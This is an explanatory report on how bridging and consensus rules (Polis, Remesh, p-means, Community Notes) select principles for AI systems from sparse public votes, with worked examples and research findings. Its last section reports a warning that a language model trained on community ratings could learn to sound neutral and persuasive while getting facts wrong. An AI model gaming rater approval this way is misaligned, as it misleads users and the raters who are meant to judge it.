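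Sparse voting weakens this blocking power. If everyone outside the minority approves a statement, its true approval is 70%, but a random sample of only 120 votes would still show at least 75% approval about one time in seven.

When a rule selects the 50 most approved statements, a minority's power to block or include a statement depends on how the other statements score. If 30 of 100 voters reject a statement that everyone else likes, its approval falls from 100% to 70%, but this keeps it out only if at least 50 other statements score higher. If the other 70 voters agree on 50 statements, no statement that only the 30 support can get in. Lackner and Maly observe that any rule that always prefers the more approved option rules out proportional representation, so 30% of the voters are not entitled to 15 of the 50 places.

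How passes are counted matters most to a minority whose concerns other people ignore. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 want an AI to follow the conventions of their sign language community, 10 object and 60 pass. If passes count toward the total, the statement has 30% approval and fails under both rules. If the organizer drops them, the statement has 75% approval and succeeds under both. However, dropping passes does not help a minority whose values the other 70 people reject.

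## Agreement across groups: the rules of Polis and Remesh

A bridging rule scores a statement by who approves it as well as by how many people do. The organizer or a software tool first divides the participants into groups. The rule then combines the statement's approval share in each group into one score, which is high only if every group approves. A statement with 90% approval in a large group and 20% in a small one can therefore win a majority and still score badly.

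The organizer has to decide how to form the groups and, separately, how to combine their approval shares. Polis forms groups from the votes and multiplies the shares. Remesh usually uses groups the organizer has fixed in advance, such as age bands or supporters of each political party, and takes the lowest share.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the platform that they helped to build sorts participants into opinion groups.

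Polis starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty, so Polis fills each empty one with the statement's average vote. In the 2023 process, these averages would have made up about 88% of a typical row. Polis leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a minimum that Small and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

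Each participant now has hundreds of numbers, one per statement, and the software reduces them to two using principal component analysis. It finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most and places each person on that scale. It then finds a second scale, unrelated to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. The more a statement divides people, the more it influences the scales, so statements that everybody approves have almost no effect. The two scales form a map on which people who vote alike tend to be close together.

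The map can leave out much of the variation in the votes. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation. The first scale, which separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, accounted for 22% of the variation. The second, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6%. The map therefore left out about 72% of the variation, and people who differed from others only on some third question would have had little chance of becoming a group.

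Sparse voting distorts the map too. When people cast few votes, their rows are mostly averages, so they land near the middle whatever they think. Polis compensates by multiplying each person's distance from the center by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. For someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.8. Small and colleagues call this treatment of missing votes somewhat ad hoc.

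Finally, the software divides the map into groups with a method called k-means. For a given number of groups, it places that many center points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group. To stop the number from changing back and forth as votes arrive, Polis adopts a new number only after it scores best four times in a row.

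Polis always looks for a division among participants and cannot report a single group, so people who broadly agree with one another will usually still end up in at least two groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that, of those with a usable group count, about 75% had two groups, 17.5% had three, and the rest had four or five.

### Multiplying the groups' approval

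Once the groups exist, Polis estimates the approval share of each statement in each group:

share = (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The vote count includes passes but not the filled-in averages, which the software uses to form the groups but not to score the statements. Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes makes the share one half when nobody in a group has voted, and pulls it toward one half when only a few people have. If four people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all of them agree, each group's share is 5/6.

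The *group-aware consensus* score is the product of these shares:

score = share in group 1 × share in group 2 × … × share in the last group

The statement with four agreements in each group scores 5/6 × 5/6, or 0.69. With a fifth agreement in each group, it would score 0.73. With a hundred or more votes, the adjustment changes the score much less, and the examples below omit it.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same score, explains that multiplying lets one small group united against a statement keep that statement's score low, even if every other group approves unanimously.

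Because the shares are multiplied and each is below 1, every additional group lowers the score, even if all the groups like the statement equally. The table shows how much approval a statement needs in every group to reach 0.723, the cut-off that the organizers of the 2023 process ended up with. The last column gives the score of a statement that 88% of every group approves.

| Number of groups | Approval needed in every group | Score at 88% approval in every group |
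|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.53 |

The statement with 88% approval becomes a principle if there are two groups but fails if there are three or more. Announcing a cut-off before the votes come in therefore doesn't fix how much approval a statement will need, because the software determines the number of groups later. Taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on would remove this effect without changing the order of the statements.

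The Computational Democracy Project says the score is more likely to select an option with 70% to 80% support in all groups than one that a couple of large groups push through. That may be true of the ranking, but with two groups, an option with 70% to 80% support in each scores between 0.49 and 0.64, well below 0.723. The organizer's choice of cut-off determines whether it gets onto the list.

A high cut-off gives small groups strong power to block statements. Suppose there are two groups and everyone in the larger one approves a statement. The larger group's share is then 1, so the score equals the smaller group's share, and the statement fails if more than 27.7% of the smaller group do not agree. That takes 84 people in a group of 300 and 28 in a group of 100. In the second case, a statement approved by 97.2% of 1,000 participants can still fail. Under a 75% consensus threshold, 251 of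 the 1,000 would have to withhold approval to block it.

The 27.7% figure applies only when everyone in the larger group agrees. If only 95% of the larger group agree, the smaller group's share must reach 76%, so about 24% of its members can block the statement by not agreeing. Since passes count as non-agreement, a group can also block a statement that most of its members support if the rest pass because they find it uninteresting. Small groups have this power under the formula regardless of the subject or their reasons.

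### The minimum rule and groups fixed in advance

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used Remesh to draft guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They scored each statement with the *minimum rule*:

score = the lowest approval share in any group

They compare it to the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. Here the worst-off member is the group that likes a statement least.

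When the score is the lowest approval rate in any group, a statement with 88% approval in every group scores 0.88 whether there are two groups or twenty. A cut-off is also easier to explain, because a minimum score of 0.70 means that at least 70% of every group approve.

Adding groups can still lower the score, even when the groups don't differ, because each one is another chance of finding a low share. Suppose 80% of every group approve a statement, and the organizer surveys 100 people from each of 20 groups. The measured shares will vary by a few points either way, and the lowest will typically be around 72%. A cut-off of 75% for the lowest share would usually reject the statement.

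The 2023 Remesh project grouped participants by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, so each person belonged to several groups. The organizer picks these categories and so decides which groups can block a statement. If the list includes religion but not occupation, a religious minority can block a statement but nurses cannot, even if they are united against it. Demographic groups also offer little protection to people who share an outlook but not a background. Polis could group them together if their outlook shows up on its opinion map.

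Fixing the groups in advance has advantages. Participants can know the groups before they vote and can object to them, and nobody's group depends on which statements other people submitted. There may also be an obvious division that the organizer wants to bridge. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, ran a process for more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expected unequal numbers from the two sides but wanted each side to have equal influence. The minimum rule suited this aim because it ignores group size. For AI principles there is usually no single obvious division, so the organizer has to guess which divisions matter.

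Remesh and Polis also handle missing votes differently. Remesh predicts how every participant would have voted on every statement, using a model that combines the votes people cast with a language model's analysis of the text, and it includes these predictions in the approval shares. In their 2025 project, Konya and colleagues worried that with many demographic groups, the rule might exclude a statement that bridged the most important division because the model had predicted, perhaps wrongly, low agreement in one subgroup. They therefore also accepted statements that did well under a second method, adapted from Community Notes on the social network X, which estimates people's viewpoints without sorting them into groups.

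Konya and colleagues had already conceded in the 2023 paper that the minimum rule ignores group size and that the least agreeable group completely dominates it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) measures how well a selection of statements represents different political groups by looking at the median group instead of the worst-off one, so that a single outlier cannot determine the result. However, nearly half the groups could dislike a statement without affecting its median score. Hafid and colleagues also observe that platforms typically do not make such choices transparent to participants.

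Neither formula requires a particular way of forming groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applies the minimum rule to the two groups that Polis found in each of four conversations. It tests the common suspicion that vague statements do well under bridging rules because each side can read its own meaning into them. More ambiguous statements did not reliably get higher scores in any of the four conversations. The sample is small, but the result counts against the idea that cross-group approval goes mainly to empty phrases.

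### Six statements, three rankings

The rules can produce very different results from the same votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on six statements, nobody skips any, and the software finds two opinion groups. Most of the 700 people in group A want an AI that guards against harm, while most of the 300 in group B want one that does what its user asks.

- **P:** The AI should tell users when it is unsure of an answer.
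- **U:** The AI should refuse requests that could put someone in danger.
- **T:** The AI should follow instructions without lecturing the user.
- **S:** The AI should keep its answers short.
- **Q:** The AI should object when a user makes an offensive joke.
- **R:** The AI should discuss any legal subject in full detail.

| Statement | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Product | Minimum |
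|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| U | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| T | 65% | 100% | 75.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| S | 72% | 72% | 72.0% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Q | 90% | 20% | 69.0% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| R | 30% | 95% | 49.5% | 0.29 | 0.30 |

If the list has room for two principles, P is always one of them. The other is U by overall approval, T by the product and S by the minimum. The choice of formula, which the voters may never have heard of, would decide whether the AI learns to refuse dangerous requests, to stop lecturing or to be brief.

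The cut-off changes both the length and the contents of the list. Majority support admits every statement except R, which falls five votes short of half. A 75% consensus threshold admits P, U and T. A product cut-off of 0.723 admits only P, and a minimum of 0.70 admits P and S. Which group loses most also depends on how strict the cut-off is. Majority support adopts Q, which 80% of group B do not approve. The product cut-off excludes U, which nearly all of group A want, and T, which nearly all of group B want, so the AI's default settles both subjects.

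The numbers are deliberately extreme, and real pools may contain many more statements like P. How often the rules disagree depends on how many statements divide the groups and how many score close to the cut-off.

### Why the product and the minimum reward different support

T beats S under the product even though group A likes it less. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain why with a smaller example. Take 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 people approve. The minimum rule gives its highest score when both groups approve at the same rate, which means 42 people from the larger group and 18 from the smaller. The product gives its highest score when equal numbers approve, 30 from each group:

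| Approvers from the group of 70 | Approvers from the group of 30 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

This is because multiplying the shares amounts to counting pairs. A statement connects two people from different groups if both approve it. The first row has 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, and the second has 30 × 30 = 900. Dividing by all 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs gives 0.36 and 0.43, the same as multiplying the shares. For a fixed total of approvals, the number of pairs is highest when both groups contribute equally. Blair and colleagues call the aim of connecting people across groups connectivity, and the aim behind the minimum rule proportionality.

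Under the product rule, an approval from the smaller group usually counts for more. In the six-statement example, one more approver in group A would raise statement S's score by about 0.001, and one more in group B would raise it by about 0.0024. This is why T, which has unanimous support in group B, comes second. Under the minimum rule, only the group with the lower share matters. For T that is group A, so each additional supporter there would raise its score, while changes in group B would have no effect as long as its share there stayed higher.

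It is hard to say which aim suits AI principles better. The minimum rule treats groups as equals, and its result is easier to defend to each of them because no group's support for a winning statement is much lower than the score suggests. Under the product rule, a gain in one group can make up for a loss in another. A statement with support of 100% and 60% scores 0.60, which beats the 0.5625 for a statement with 75% and 75%. An organizer that wants to avoid imposing anything on an unwilling group probably has more reason to use the minimum, while the product makes more sense for finding statements that many people from opposite sides have in common.

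The product can also give a higher score when all of a statement's opponents are in one group than when they are split between groups, although Polis's designers chose it to respect minority dissent. Suppose 30 people from each of two groups approve a statement and 40 people do not. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all 40 are in the larger group and the score is 0.43. If each group has 50 members, 20 of the 40 are in each group and the score is 0.36. This cannot change the ranking within a single process, because the groups are the same for every statement, but it does affect whether a statement reaches a fixed cut-off.

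### A dial between overall approval and the minimum

An organizer does not have to choose between ignoring groups and obeying the least agreeable one. Blair and colleagues describe a family of scores called *p-means* that runs from one to the other. For two groups with approval shares a₁ and a₂, where w is the fraction of voters in the first group, the score is:

score = (w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

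At p = 1, the score is overall approval. As p falls, the lower approval share counts for more, and as p goes to minus infinity, the score approaches the minimum of the two shares. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the family uses the weighted product a₁ʷ × a₂¹⁻ʷ there. Unlike the Polis product, this one weights each group by its size.

Applied to the three statements that compete for second place in the six-statement example, the family gives these scores:

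| Statement | p = 1 (overall approval) | p = 0 | p = −2 | p = −10 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| T | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| S | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

U ranks second until p drops to almost −6, when S replaces it. T never takes second place as p changes, although it ranks second under the Polis product. A moderate setting such as p = −2 lowers U's score for its weaker support in group B without letting that group alone decide the ranking.

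In the 2023 paper on Remesh, Konya and colleagues propose a similar formula with two settings. One controls how much extra weight goes to groups that like a statement less, and the other controls how much weight goes to large groups. Different settings produce overall approval, the minimum rule and various compromises, such as weighting each group by the square root of its size. Konya and colleagues consider the right choice an open question and think it may depend on the situation.

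Such families of rules make the organizer's discretion visible, because anyone can see that a setting of −2 is a choice and ask why it is not −1. They also give the organizer more options, so it matters even more that the organizer fixes the setting before the votes come in.

### When the groups change

Every bridging score also depends on how people are divided into groups. In the six-statement example, the software could split group A into two halves of 350 people that vote alike on everything except T, which 95% of one half and 35% of the other approve. Nobody has changed a vote, and group A's average approval of T is still 65%. With three groups, U scores 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.58, S scores 0.37 and T drops to 0.95 × 0.35 × 1.00 = 0.33. The product rule now picks P and U, as overall approval does, while the minimum rule still picks P and S.

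Something like this can easily happen on Polis because the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrive. The software updates the map as people vote, and each update starts from the previous grouping. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone, keeping Polis's other rules, and got a different number in 42 of them (higher in 33, lower in 9). Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better. But going from two groups to three raises the approval needed at a cut-off of 0.723 from 85% to 90%. Nobody can reproduce the original groups from the data Polis exports.

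Gelauff suggests that organizers run their own analysis on the complete data after voting closes. This would make the groups reproducible, but it would also let organizers choose how to form the groups after seeing the votes, so they should publish their method beforehand.

Blair and colleagues measured how much the grouping matters in a real conversation with 371 statements. When they used Polis's own groups, their calculation matched the official scores almost perfectly. When they formed groups from the final votes, following the Polis method as closely as they could, one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a correlation of 0.93. Selecting the top 50 statements would therefore probably lead to less change than applying a fixed cut-off, though statements near the edge of the list could change places under either method.

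The most striking case that Blair and colleagues give is from an experiment at the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the most approval, at 47%, and his supporters came from across the political range. He seems an ideal bridging candidate, and he came first under both of the measures that Blair and colleagues propose, but the Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12. They attribute this to the particular groups that the software found. In data from the 2002 election, the Polis score and one of their measures ranked the same candidate first.

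The three measures also ranked different statements first. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the Polis score ranked first a comment predicting that customers would face higher prices and might spend less, which 59% of voters approved. One of the alternatives ranked first a comment that every business should pay a livable wage, which 63% approved. The other ranked first a comment calling the measure a good but imperfect start on income inequality, which 72% approved. An organizer summarizing the conversation's "common ground" could have begun with any of the three, depending on the measure used.

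Blair and colleagues also compared the measures on three small sets of complete votes, two from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a Czech university's selection of tutorials. Here the measures gave similar rankings, and in two of the three sets they all produced the same winner. The sets had between 60 and 82 voters and no obvious political division, which may be why the choice of measure mattered little.

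### Scores from few votes

The French ballots were complete, so Blair and colleagues could hide some votes and check whether each measure still produced the same ranking. The Polis score became noticeably less reliable when they hid more than half. They then hid votes in a more realistic pattern, imitating how Polis chooses which statements to show people. When few votes remained, the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the full-ballot ranking, while their own measures stayed stable. In the Polis conversations they examined, the typical participant pool had cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

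That comparison is probably too hard on Polis. With 12 candidates, 15.5% of the votes is fewer than two per person, whereas participants in the 2023 process cast 34 votes each at a slightly lower percentage. The method that Blair and colleagues describe also drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. If a random 15% of the 2007 votes remained, that rule would keep only about two of the 2,836 voters, too few to form meaningful groups. The experiment does show that the score fails badly when people vote very little, but the 371-statement comparison is better evidence for conversations with dozens of votes per person.

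Even if we knew the groups with certainty, the score would be imprecise when a statement has few votes. Suppose 85% of each group approve of a statement, and it receives 84 votes from a larger group and 36 from a smaller one. Its true score is 0.72, but random variation in who votes gives the measured score a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction. The overall approval share, based on the same 120 votes, has a margin of about 6 percentage points. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had only 79 votes per statement.

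Polis does not spread its votes evenly either. Its formula for picking the next statement to show someone favors new statements, statements that separate the groups and statements that people have so far agreed with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement has 121 times the weight of an equally divisive one with unanimous disagreement. This makes good use of people's time if the aim is to find consensus, but a statement that gets a few disagreements or passes early on may never collect enough votes to recover. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software error switched this weighting off and Polis picked statements with equal probability, so organizers who ran conversations then unintentionally used a different procedure.

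### Replacing the single set of groups

Blair and colleagues think the underlying mistake is relying on one division of the participants, and they propose using many. To score a statement, they take another statement from the pool and split the voters into those who approved that second statement and those who did not. They calculate the first statement's approval share on each side and combine the two shares with a formula such as the minimum. They repeat this for every statement in the pool and average the results. The score therefore reflects every disagreement in the votes, and no single clustering can rule out a statement.

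Suppose six people vote. Persons 1 to 4 approve statement X, and persons 1 and 5 approve statement Y. If we group the voters by their vote on Y, X is approved by one of the two people who approve Y and three of the four who don't. X's approval shares in the two groups are 1/2 and 3/4, so their product is 0.375 and their minimum is 0.5.

They prove that any bridging score must take this averaged form if it treats all voters alike, stays the same when every voter is duplicated, and gives two combined pools of statements the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each. One version, which they call pairwise disagreement, adds up how often each pair of people who approve a statement disagree about everything else. A statement therefore scores well if many people approve it and those people disagree about much else.

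The third condition is the most debatable. It counts every statement in the pool equally when defining disagreement, so an argument that participants have submitted in five wordings counts five times. Removing duplicates or leaving in a few off-topic statements would change the scores. Blair and colleagues accept that their approach works only if the pool reflects the divisions that matter, and they suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments, as judged by human moderators or a language model. An organizer using the method would no longer need to choose the groups, but would decide through moderation what counts as a disagreement.

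*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticizes both Polis and Remesh for checking approval only in groups specified beforehand, and instead looks for statements with a guarantee for every possible subset of voters. This avoids having to draw lines between groups, but requires deciding how large a subset must be before its objections count.

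## Community Notes: estimating agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, also rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, but it places them along a scale instead of sorting them into groups. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note under the post if it scores high enough. The program began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter.

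Community Notes first used a consensus threshold of 84%, which researchers found a coordinated group could abuse. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging rule that Twitter developed to replace it. In surveys of Twitter users, the new rule was better than the threshold at picking notes that people with different political affiliations found helpful. People who saw the selected notes on Twitter were also less likely to reshare the annotated posts.

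### How the model explains a rating

The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula, which statisticians call a *matrix factorization* model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of the rater. It is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
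- i_n is the general helpfulness of the note, whoever rates it.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint scale with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction.

The note's score is i_n alone. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's core model classifies a note as helpful if its score is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if its score is below −0.05. Notes in between need more ratings.

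The software estimates all the terms from the ratings alone, without data on raters' politics. It chooses values that keep both the squared prediction errors and a penalty for large values small. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each leniency or helpfulness term plus 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint position. Because the penalty for a helpfulness term is five times that for an equally large viewpoint position, the software uses viewpoint to explain ratings wherever it can.

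### Notes with the same approval and different scores

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and every rater is at either −1 or +1 on the viewpoint scale. Call these sides left and right. Three notes each receive eight helpful ratings and two unhelpful ones. With the penalties above, the software would estimate:

| Note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share helpful | Viewpoint (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
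|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| C | 8 of 10 | no ratings | 80% | −0.42 | 0.08 |

X would show only note B. The model fits note A as left-leaning and modestly helpful, predicting a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from a rater on the right. All of note C's raters are on the left, so it is impossible to tell from their ratings whether the note is helpful or just appeals to the left. Because of the penalties, the software attributes five-sixths of the note's above-average appeal to viewpoint. All three notes would have passed a 75% consensus threshold and failed Birdwatch's original 84% rule.

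When both sides have rated a note, its score in this example is almost exactly the average of the two sides' approval shares, minus 0.3. The number of raters on each side hardly affects the score, so one side cannot get a note approved just by supplying more raters. However, strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. A note with 100% approval on the left and 60% on the right scores the same as one with 80% on both, while the minimum rule would give them 0.60 and 0.80.

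In this example, a note that one side approves unanimously needs only about 40% approval from the other side. Under the Polis score, with the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, it would need 72%. The 40% figure depends on the assumed μ, and real raters are spread along the scale, but the comparison shows that a bridging rule does not have to give each side strong blocking power.

### What X has added to the model

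X has added several checks to this core. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists a limit on a note's viewpoint position, which must be less than 0.5 from zero in either direction, and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. X also runs separate models for particular topics and for groups of raters it defines by region, country or language.

In documentation from March 2025, X says it delays notes by at least 30 minutes, and by up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. The matrix factorization still determines the final status. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) also mentions software that looks for cliques of accounts that rate together. In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate scores, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews moderation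 decisions at Meta.

These layers make the rule harder to explain than a 75% threshold, but X publishes its code and ratings data, so outsiders can rerun the model. Most of the evidence below comes from researchers who did.

### One scale instead of groups

Unlike Polis, Community Notes does not divide people into groups, so a note's score cannot drop because the software has identified a third group. Wojcik and colleagues point out that this avoids the extra assumptions that clustering requires.

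The model also learns only from actual ratings, so it does not need the averages that Polis fills in for missing votes. The penalties pull the scores of people with few ratings toward zero, so the software treats them as neutral until there is evidence otherwise.

The main weakness of the Community Notes model is that it uses only one scale. Two raters may have the same politics but differ in whether they trust public health agencies. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but a model that puts them at the same point on a left-right scale does not count this as agreement across viewpoints. X keeps a single scale to avoid overfitting (mistaking random patterns in the ratings for real ones) and expects to add more scales as its data grow.

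Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint scale is enough. They hid 2% of the 55.7 million ratings in a public dataset and measured how well models with different numbers of scales predicted them. On a range from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no scale and 0.309 with one. A second scale reduced it noticeably, to 0.290, but a third reduced it only to 0.289.

They also estimated raters' positions without using any ratings of notes about COVID or Ukraine. The second scale still improved predictions of how raters judged notes on these two subjects, and improved them more than the first scale did. It therefore seems to capture something about the raters and not just the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, though they did not measure trust directly.

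A larger dataset of 212.9 million ratings included notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people along the first scale. Of these notes, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided people least along the second scale, but only 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Adding a second scale to the model would not by itself get more of the latter group published, because their general-helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model. It would let an organizer see which side of a hidden disagreement supported a note and decide whether that support should count.

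A public vote on AI principles could easily have more than one such division. Some participants may disagree about politics, others about religion or how much to trust the company that builds the chatbot. A single scale would mostly capture the largest of these divisions.

### Notes that never appear

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analyzed all the notes X had released by March 2025, nearly 1.9 million with 135 million ratings. It also estimated the political positions of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed, and compared these with the positions the Community Notes model had found. The model's scale closely followed the main political divide in every country. For two notes from opposite sides of the scale, which note was on which side could be identified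 from the political positions of the authors of the posts they were attached to about 81% of the time, on average.

X showed 12% of the notes arguing that a post was misleading and classed 3% as not helpful. The other 85% never reached a conclusive status, because they got too few ratings from people with different viewpoints or because those people disagreed. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also reports that about 10% of notes are rated helpful and that this share is falling. The study found that contributors write more notes after X publishes one of theirs, so a low success rate may gradually discourage writers.

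Notes about elections did worse than others in all four countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared, over a period from one month before each election to one week after:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X showed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarizing content by design, because a rule that requires agreement across the main political divide tends to fail on subjects that split people along that divide.

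These figures alone cannot show how many accurate notes the rule held back, because election notes may be worse on average, since people are more likely to use them to argue. Individual cases give clearer evidence. In June 2026, a false rumor spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 votes in a ballot count. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote fifty notes to debunk it and none appeared, because raters could not agree even on verifiable facts.

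Small communities also struggle to find enough raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. X published 7.8% of these, compared with 10.9% of all notes, and the typical Greek note had about half as many ratings as the typical note overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. The rule therefore does not seem to treat Greek notes worse, but they rarely receive enough ratings for it to work. Of the ten language communities studied, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment.

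### Manipulation and conformity

People who know how a bridging rule works can try to exploit it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. A minority of the simulated raters deliberately marked helpful notes down. The algorithm held back a substantial share of the helpful notes and was very sensitive to biased raters. Because the study simulated the core method, it shows where the model is weak but not how often manipulation succeeds against X's full set of defenses.

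This weakness arises partly because the model, after accounting for viewpoint, gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes estimating how well each rater distinguishes good notes from bad ones. In tests on widely seen notes, this version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less.

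According to X's *Contributor scores* documentation, Community Notes gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying which notes people with different points of view will find helpful. Since September 2022, contributors have also had a public Rating Impact score, which rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes.

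Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this gives people a reason to guess the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. In their model, a rater reports a mixture of the two:

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

Here ρ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the rater puts on honesty. If ρ is 0.6, a rater who thinks a note is worthless (0) but expects the consensus to call it helpful (1) reports 0.4. The paper assumes that ρ falls as a note becomes more controversial, and proves that the software will then misjudge the helpfulness of some notes and underestimate the size of the minority, because some of its members look like part of the majority.

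To see whether this had happened, they recalculated everyone's positions week by week from June 2022 to May 2023. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterward, and those who remained were closer to the center. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between viewpoint match and a helpful rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

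The pattern fits the theory that people in the minority learned to hold back, but does not prove it. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may have changed who took part and what they argued about. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparisons of controversial and other topics descriptive. Their strongest reply to the objection about who took part is that raters who joined before the change shifted more than those who joined just after it.

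One proposal is to weight raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint and leniency, instead of by agreement with the result, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. In a test on a year of real ratings, this lowered the average size of the prediction error by about 6%.

Participants in the 2023 Anthropic and CIP process had no comparable reason to conform, since nothing depended on whether their votes matched the result. But an organizer could create that incentive by keeping a standing panel and scoring its members by how often they agree with the final list. The votes would then show more agreement than the members felt, whatever the counting rule.

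### Training on community ratings

The model could shape AI in two ways. An organizer could use it to select statements, as they would use the Polis score, or a developer could train an AI directly on the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose the second in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Their method, *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, would train a language model to write better notes.

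First, a reward model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note. The software uses those predictions to estimate the note's general-helpfulness score, and training rewards the language model for notes that score highly. The reward therefore depends on predicted agreement across viewpoints, whereas ordinary training on human feedback often relies on comparisons by a small group of paid workers.

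Li and colleagues warn that a simple version of this would push the language model toward a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. The language model could also learn to sound persuasive and neutral while getting the facts wrong, since raters can mistake that style for accuracy.

X has adopted part of this vision by letting AI accounts write notes, which human contributors then rate. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts in data from September 2025 through March 2026. This arrangement does not require training an AI on the ratings.

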